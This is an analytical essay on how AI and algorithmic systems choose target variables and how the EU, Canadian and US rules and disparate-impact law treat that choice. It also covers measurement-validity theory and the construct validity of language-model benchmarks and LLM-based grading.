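The AI Act is more lenient toward systems already on the market. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives private companies an incentive to keep a badly chosen target, since replacing it might well count as a significant change and bring the system under the rules.

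### Could a developer comply while predicting cost?

Suppose a company sells a European public health service a tool for deciding who is eligible for extra nursing, and trains it to predict cost, as the American hospital software did. The company could fill in its file like this:

| What the file must cover | What the company could write | What would expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the data | Spending represents need, because sicker patients get more care | Comparing spending with diagnoses and blood tests |
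| What the system optimises for | Accurate forecasts of next year's spending | Asking whether the programme is meant to treat illness or save money |
| Possible biases | Forecasts match actual spending in every ethnic group | Comparing how ill patients with the same score are |
| Performance measures | Share of all spending among the patients selected | Share of all chronic illness among them |

A company could fill in the middle column in good faith with cost as its target, and so complete the paperwork. It is less certain that the company would have complied with the law, which requires it to examine biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer who knows the American findings could hardly defend checking only its spending forecasts. The law also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias, so the company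 could check for bias beyond those forecasts. As Orrick points out, the July amendment extends this permission to others without adding any duty to look for bias.

A developer could also describe the product as a forecast of spending. Article 10's standard for data depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the developer states, so spending would then be the right target by definition, and the hospital would be the one treating the forecast as a measure of need. The Act partly addresses this by giving the developer's duties to a user who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, so the hospital would have to justify a target that the developer chose.

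Under Article 82, regulators can demand changes to a system that endangers health or fundamental rights, even if it complies with the Act. Patients have less power. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions, but it doesn't mention the target. A hospital might tell a patient that a low risk score counted against them without explaining that the score predicted their medical bills.

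### Canada's question about proxies

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about individuals. It covers scores that officials see before deciding, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive doesn't cover provincial hospitals, which provide most of the country's hospital care.

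The 2023 version of the directive requires departments to test data and models for unintended bias, and to check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. Hospital bills could be all three and still be a poor measure of illness.

Departments must also complete an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions, on subjects such as the reasons for automation, the data and the effects on clients. The choice of target isn't one of its listed risk areas. A team that doesn't know an answer should select the option with the lowest score, which for a risk question means the lowest risk. A project that scores 88 of the 169 risk points, or 52 per cent, falls into Level III. If the team doesn't know the answer to a question that accounts for four of those points, the score drops to just under 50 per cent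 and the project to Level II, where the 2023 rules allowed a system to make final decisions without a human.

The Government of Canada has independent experts review every project at Level II or above. Its *Complete the review checklist* requires them to say whether the evidence shows that "the selection of proxies and features is appropriate for the intended use". This is the most direct question about proxies in the current AI rules described here, but a reviewer could take "proxies" to mean features that correlate with race or sex and never consider the target.

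The review also comes late. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends assessing a nearly finished system just before launch. The department must publish the review or a summary, but it can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. A Canadian department could therefore follow the directive and still predict cost in place of need. At Level I no outside expert would review that choice, and at higher levels the department might have to reject an expert's objection to it.

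The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed another way to notice a bad target: making departments record complaints and cases where staff overrule the system. Allegheny County stopped predicting new reports partly because screeners disagreed with high scores.

### The American government's own systems

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" systems, those that serve as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, its expected benefits, the quality and suitability of the data, and the likely effects on civil rights. Someone who hadn't worked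 on the system had to review the assessment.

An agency that chose cost as its target could meet these requirements by calling spending data suitable and showing that its forecasts were accurate. A careful reviewer might object, but the memorandum didn't tell reviewers to compare the target with the programme's goal. It also didn't apply to private hospitals, employers or lenders.

### When another target would do the job

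Under American discrimination law, an employer may have to defend its target if the results differ between groups, though it doesn't have to explain the target in advance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets workers challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended it to, which is known as disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the workers can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

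A different target could be such an alternative. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 sales jobs (the figures are invented):

| Target | Men hired | Women hired | Average profit per hire over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 33 | 17 | $60,000 |
| First-year sales | 26 | 24 | $61,000 |

If the employer's purpose is a profitable sales force, predicting sales serves it at least as well and nearly closes the gap. If the purpose is to reduce turnover, a model of sales may not count as an alternative. The outcome of the case can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the goal, which is the same question the employer faced when it formulated the problem. If the court describes the goal narrowly, the only possible alternative to the original model is a better model of the same outcome.

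The law is less clear when the alternative is slightly worse for the employer. If the second row showed $58,000, the employer would argue that sales served its purpose less well. Congress didn't settle how much worse an alternative may be. In 1991 it referred courts back to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that had favoured employers.

Workers also need evidence of how people chosen using the other target would have performed, but the firm has records only for those it hired. Barocas and Selbst doubted that the doctrine would lead to liability in many data-mining cases, since a court is likely to accept a model that accurately predicts something related to the job.

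### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to make enforcing it a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination, then moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

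An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue employers on this ground. But they now have to do so without the commission's investigators, a serious disadvantage when the evidence about alternative targets is in the employer's database. Patients have fewer options because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations that apply to recipients of federal money. Those regulations are effective only if agencies are willing to enforce them.

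States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One complaint concerned the use of a feature, the average default rate at an applicant's college. Features are easier to challenge than targets because an outsider can point to a column and ask for it to be removed.

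### Two challenges to the target itself

Regulators once objected directly to the target in the hospital software, which used past spending to judge patients' needs. In an October 2019 letter, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Optum said publicly that the cost model predicted cost very well, as it was designed to do. That was true, but it didn't address whether spending measured need. Because the letter was a demand rather than a ruling, it set no standard for an acceptable target.

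The Supreme Court had considered a similar problem in 1975, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. A paper mill in North Carolina used general ability tests that disproportionately excluded Black workers. To defend the tests, the company had an expert compare employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings, much as a developer today might train a model on managers' ratings. The supervisors' only instruction was to say which of two workers did the better job. The court found no way of knowing what they meant by "better", or whether they all meant the same thing. It also objected that the study covered experienced, mostly white employees, while the applicants were younger and more often Black.

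The 1978 guidelines, jointly adopted by several federal agencies, turned this kind of criticism into instructions. If an employer defended a test that had a disparate impact by showing that it predicted job performance, the employer was supposed to explain why it had chosen that measure of performance and what evidence it had considered. It also had to check the measure for bias and look for suitable alternatives. Employers could use some outcomes, including production rate, absenteeism and length of service, without a full study of the job if they could show that those outcomes mattered.

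An employer following these instructions couldn't justify a target by accuracy alone. But the guidelines apply only to employment, and because they are agency guidance, the agencies can withdraw them without Congress's approval.

### Decisions made before anyone opens the file

CarCorp's team adopted its threshold of 500 informally, because it made the data easier to use. Under the EU's rules, a similar company would have to describe its final target before selling the system. It's unclear whether it would also have to disclose that its original target was dealers' decisions, which it abandoned for lack of records. Article 10 covers data gaps, but only those that prevent compliance with the Act. A strict regulator could argue that Annex IV's "methods and steps" of development include abandoned targets, but a company could just as easily read the phrase as the steps that led to the finished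 product. A project that stops before launch, as CarCorp's did, needs no technical documentation.

The stated reasons may also be unreliable. Someone who writes the file a year later may not have taken part in the decision, and even people who did can misjudge what influenced them. In Anthropic's experiment, most analysts repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

Still, a late explanation could help. Somebody at CarCorp would have had to write that a score above 500 was supposed to represent a lead that dealers would finance, and a colleague might then have asked for evidence. In Canada, departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, so a reviewer who sees both versions can ask why the project description changed. The public normally sees only the final version.

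Recording the changes as they happen would take very little effort. Programmers routinely use software that logs every edit to their code, including the line that defines the label, and they could add a sentence explaining each new target. But American firms have a reason not to, because a note showing that a firm compared two targets and kept the one with the larger gap between groups could help workers prove that it had refused a less discriminatory alternative. A firm that never makes the comparison creates no such evidence. A rule requiring every developer to compare targets and keep the results would remove that advantage, because having no record would itself break the rule.

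## If the goal is settled by negotiation, what can a measure be valid for?

A law that made every developer compare targets would still need a standard for judging them. Coston and colleagues define a measure or model as valid if it closely reflects the construct "that the designer intends to measure". But at CarCorp the designers' intentions kept changing to suit the data, and Passi and Barocas think that lead quality didn't exist as a variable until the staff defined it. Together, these positions seem to let a team make any target valid by changing what it intends to measure. CarCorp could say that a good lead means a credit score above 500, and a hospital could say that need means next year's bills. An accurate model of either target would then count as valid.

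Nobody in this debate wants that result. Coston and colleagues treat medical costs and re-arrests as mismatched targets, though their definition leaves open which intention counts when a team has had several. Passi and Barocas give no test for when a goal has been stretched too far. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a measure valid, and their rival accounts suggest different limits.

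### Valid for a particular conclusion

The psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity in 1989 as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions" based on a measurement (quoted in Larroulet Philippi, 2021, *Valid for What?*). On this view, a score can be valid for one conclusion and not for another, so anyone assessing its validity has to list the conclusions people will draw from it.

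| Conclusion drawn from a high score | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This applicant's credit score is above 500 | Credit reports |
| A dealer will finance this applicant | Dealers' decisions |
| Dealers who get such leads will renew their contracts | Renewals |
| This patient will cost a lot next year | Next year's bills |
| This patient is seriously ill | Diagnoses and blood tests |
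| Extra nursing will help this patient | A trial of the nursing programme |

If CarCorp redefines quality as a score above 500, it makes the first row its official goal but gains no new evidence for the second and third rows, and it still has to persuade dealers to renew. The hospital is in the same position with its bills. Redefining the goal changes which question the model is used to answer, but the original question remains, and the model is no more useful for answering it.

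Messick's account doesn't settle which row an institution should aim for. A hospital could say openly that it selects patients to save money, and show that doing so does save money. Since Messick's definition of validity covers actions as well as inferences, critics could still call the selection inappropriate, but they would then be arguing mainly about ethics.

Larroulet Philippi also objects that Messick has defined validation, our justification for trusting a measure, rather than validity itself. A new thermometer may read the temperature correctly before anybody has checked it. Larroulet Philippi does agree that validity depends on purpose, and gives the example of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has 17 questions, some about sleep. The scale may be good enough to show that one region has more depression than another. But it can mislead in a drug trial, because a drug that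 merely helps people sleep will improve their scores even if they are as depressed as before.

Researchers choose the purpose, but whether the scale misleads them depends on what the drug does. So a measure's validity can be relative to a purpose without being up to the designer. This also means that two measures may have no overall ranking. In the hospital study, predicted cost was the better guide to next year's spending, while predicted illness was the better guide to who would be sick.

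### Does the thing exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a measure of an attribute is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A designer can't make an attribute exist by intending to measure it.

CarCorp's staff had such different ideas of lead quality that they did not all refer to a single attribute. If Passi and Barocas are right that quality was only a product of the staff's definitions, the first condition fails and no target could have been a valid measure of it, which is the opposite of the feared result. Something narrower, such as a particular dealer's willingness to finance a particular person, exists and affects the dealer's decisions. CarCorp could have measured that, as long as it didn't treat the result as a measure of everything its staff had meant by quality.

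Health need comes closer to meeting the first condition, because people are ill whether or not a hospital has defined illness. But illness also causes spending, so on a literal reading medical bills are a valid measure of illness, even though they understated how sick Black patients were. Larroulet Philippi similarly objects that if intelligence slightly raises people's incomes, and people with higher incomes take more holidays, then a survey of leisure travel would count as a valid intelligence test.

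Borsboom and colleagues could reply that a valid measure needn't be a good one. This is consistent, but it gives up the word's main use, which is to tell others they can rely on a measure. A stricter rule might require the results to respond to every change in the attribute and to nothing else. That would rule out medical bills, which also depend on access to care, but it would also rule out every medical test that misses a few cases. The causal account is therefore better at exposing a construct that refers to nothing real than at rejecting a poor proxy for something real.

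### Correlations without a theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, examine how researchers validate questionnaires about well-being. The usual method is to check that a measure fits with everything else known about the construct. They think this method is sound in principle, but they object that researchers calculate the correlations and skip the question of what well-being is.

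Correlations alone can't show which measure of well-being is valid, because in well-being research almost everything correlates with almost everything else. Questionnaires that ask people to judge their lives as a whole track material prosperity more closely. Questionnaires about feelings are more closely related to whether people had friends to count on, learned something new, or felt that others treated them with respect. Both kinds are accepted as measures of well-being. Which is better depends on what well-being consists of, and we can't learn that from another correlation.

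Skipping the theory can also affect what goes into a questionnaire. PANAS, a popular mood scale, began as a long list of English words for moods, which its designers shortened using statistics. The final version includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety.

Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to check what they call normative validity, which is whether a measure respects the reasons the construct matters. Health need matters because ill people suffer when they don't get help. A measure that gives patients a lower score because they couldn't get treatment goes against that reason, however well it correlates with illness on average. Lead quality mattered to CarCorp because it wanted dealers to keep paying. That reason also gives us a test, but a weak one, since any definition that kept the dealers happy would pass.

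An obvious difficulty with the proposal is that people disagree about why things matter. Alexandrova and Haybron accept this, and for now ask only that articles on validation discuss the question briefly.

### Why need is harder to redefine than lead quality

A patient's kidney disease existed before anyone designed a nursing programme, and blood tests can detect it however much the hospital spends. Patients and doctors also have their own understanding of what needing care means, and they can object when a software company uses the term differently. "Lead quality", by contrast, was mostly CarCorp's own term. Hardly anyone outside the business had a view about what it should mean, and most of the dealers whose decisions might have contradicted the new definition never reported those decisions.

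"Need" can reasonably mean how ill someone is or how much they would gain from help. A patient in the last weeks of cancer may be much sicker than one with uncontrolled diabetes, but a nurse who arranges appointments might prevent more harm to the patient with diabetes. A hospital has to choose between these meanings, and people can fairly negotiate over the choice. But under either meaning, being unable to get time off work to see a doctor doesn't reduce a patient's need for care.

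A hospital may also decide to make saving money its goal instead of need. This replaces the old goal rather than improving how it is measured. If the hospital also renames the goal, everyone can see the change. An elastic goal is most harmful when its name stays the same, because people keep drawing the old conclusions from the new number.

### Disputes about values and disputes about measurement

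People who agree on what a construct means can still disagree about how to measure it, and evidence can help settle that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a disagreement about what the construct should mean is a dispute about values and should be treated as one. Their main example is fairness. Computer scientists have proposed many formulas for it and usually debate them as if they were rival measures of the same thing.

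Some of these formulas express individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. Others express group fairness, which compares groups such as men and women. A firm that hires equal shares of men and women meets one kind of group standard, but it may still have hired one woman and rejected another who was just as able. Individual fairness is incomplete until somebody defines "similar". One framework that Jacobs and Wallach discuss assumes that a computer can accurately work out each candidate's true quality from recorded features, which the employer looking for good salespeople couldn't do.

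The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS. Julia Angwin and colleagues compared its error rates by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, they found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were more likely to have received a low one. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because it was followed by reoffending equally often.

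An invented example shows how both can be right. Each group has 100 defendants, and more people in group A have a new arrest on record.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk ratings | 40 | 16 |
| High-risk ratings followed by an arrest | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| New arrests that the tool missed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False alarms among people with no new arrest | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

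A high-risk rating means the same in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people in group A who are not later arrested are four times as likely to get one. To match group A's false-alarm rate while missing the same share of arrests, the tool would have to raise 16 false alarms in group B instead of 4. Only 12 of its 28 high-risk ratings there, or 43 per cent, would then be followed by an arrest, so a judge would have to read the same rating differently for each group.

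The conflict doesn't come from these particular numbers. Let $p$ be the share of a group with a new arrest, $t$ the share of those people whom the tool rates high-risk, and $v$ the share of high-risk ratings that an arrest follows. Among $n$ people the tool makes $npt$ correct high-risk ratings. These are a fraction $v$ of all its high-risk ratings, so it must also raise $npt(1-v)/v$ false alarms. Dividing by the $n(1-p)$ people with no new arrest gives

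$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; t\; \frac{1-v}{v}.$$

If $t$ and $v$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm ($v=1$) or never identifies a future arrest ($t=0$).

Better modelling therefore won't reconcile the two sides while the tool still makes false alarms. Somebody has to decide whether it matters more that a judge can read every score the same way, or that people who won't be arrested again face the same chance of a damaging label. Jacobs and Wallach worry that presenting this choice as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most.

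But the line between values and measurement is harder to draw in this case than they suggest. The two standards clash because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, and those records count arrests. If the groups actually reoffend equally often and the police catch one of them more, a tool could satisfy both standards when judged against offences. So people would have to settle a question about measurement before they knew whether they faced a conflict of values.

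### Four levels, and tests of "reasoning"

*Position*, by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), brings the two lines of work together, and its co-authors include both Jacobs and Barocas. They (the co-authors) discuss how to evaluate generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. They adapt a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which separates four things that people tend to treat as one. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to an invented benchmark, or standard test, of mathematical reasoning.

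| Level | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | Reasoning, as teachers, philosophers and psychologists understand it |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | Solving unfamiliar algebra problems by steps that each follow from the last |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure for getting a number | 500 problems and a rule for marking the steps |
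| Measurements | The numbers | 64% of solutions have no invalid step |

Suppose the same model gets the right final answer to 82 per cent of the problems. Someone who defines reasoning as reaching correct answers will report 82, and someone who requires valid steps will report 64. They agree on the marking but disagree about the second level, and they may not notice if neither has written down a definition.

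Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Existing mathematics benchmarks are based on different ideas of what to test, such as problem-solving ability for MATH and possible contributions to mathematical research for FrontierMath. Some score the answers, while others score the steps or check whether any are redundant. Researchers have found that some results correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

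*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they were measuring, or had no definition at all. For slightly under half, the developers had published neither an argument nor evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to.

These figures don't establish Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Jacobs and Wallach's standard allows a contested concept if the developer states which meaning the test uses. A test that nobody has validated may still measure what it was meant to. A poor test of reasoning is also no evidence that a model can't reason.

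Combining many benchmarks can reduce the effect of any one test's faults, but the combined scores may still not measure the intended abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers use psychologists' methods to extract a few underlying abilities from many test scores, the "abilities" are often stand-ins for the size of the model. Some correlation is expected, since bigger models may well reason better, but a reasoning score that merely tracks size provides no information beyond the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on the effects of scale.

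A team that uses the four levels can still negotiate its goal. Wallach and colleagues expect that cost and feasibility will sometimes force a team to revise its systematised concept, much as missing data forced CarCorp to revise its target. But the team will have a written definition to revise. If CarCorp had written "a good lead is one that the dealer who receives it will finance", somebody would have had to delete that sentence before adopting the threshold of 500. A determined team could still rewrite its definition to fit whatever data it had, but each new definition would be a new claim, and the team would have to check whether the evidence for the old one still applied.

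### Who writes the definition?

At CarCorp, only company staff took part in defining quality. Coston and colleagues' definitions would allow this. They tie validity to what the designer intends, and bring in the values of "relevant stakeholders and communities" only under a separate heading, value alignment. Affected people would then have a say in whether a model is acceptable but not in what it should measure. If Jacobs and Wallach are right that choosing between meanings is a choice between values, this gives them a say too late. (The guidebook that Coston later helped to develop does include front-line staff and community advocates in discussions of a tool's goals.)

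Wallach and colleagues think a written definition makes it easier to involve more people, because users, policymakers and members of marginalised groups can argue with a sentence more easily than with code. They imagine a team that wants to count demeaning remarks in a chatbot's output and looks for phrases that liken a group of people to animals, objects or diseases. Someone with a disability might point out that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which an engineer might never have thought to include.

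A narrow set of people seems to write many of the definitions. Branford and Kraft cite a study, which Kraft co-wrote, of 20 question-answering benchmarks for models. Elite Western institutions created most of the popular ones, and several had too many questions about men and about Western places. Wider participation would help with these gaps, but it wouldn't produce agreement. A car dealer wants a sale and a borrower wants a loan they can afford, so discussing what "a good lead" means might only make it clearer that it can't mean both.

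Sometimes nobody defines the concept being measured, and a language model in effect supplies the definition. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 articles in leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments, mostly to label texts. In 29 of the articles' 50 measurement tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and didn't define it. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without defining the term. For 8 of the 50 tasks, the articles reported no validation.

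The same thing happens when researchers use one language model to grade another's writing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares three papers that had models grade the "fluency" of summaries from the same benchmark. One paper used the benchmark's definition with some confusing additions, one wrote its own, and one gave none. It also cites evidence that models often grade by a different meaning of a criterion than the one defined in the prompt. So besides writing a definition, researchers need people who understand it to label a sample of the same texts, to check whether the model is applying it.
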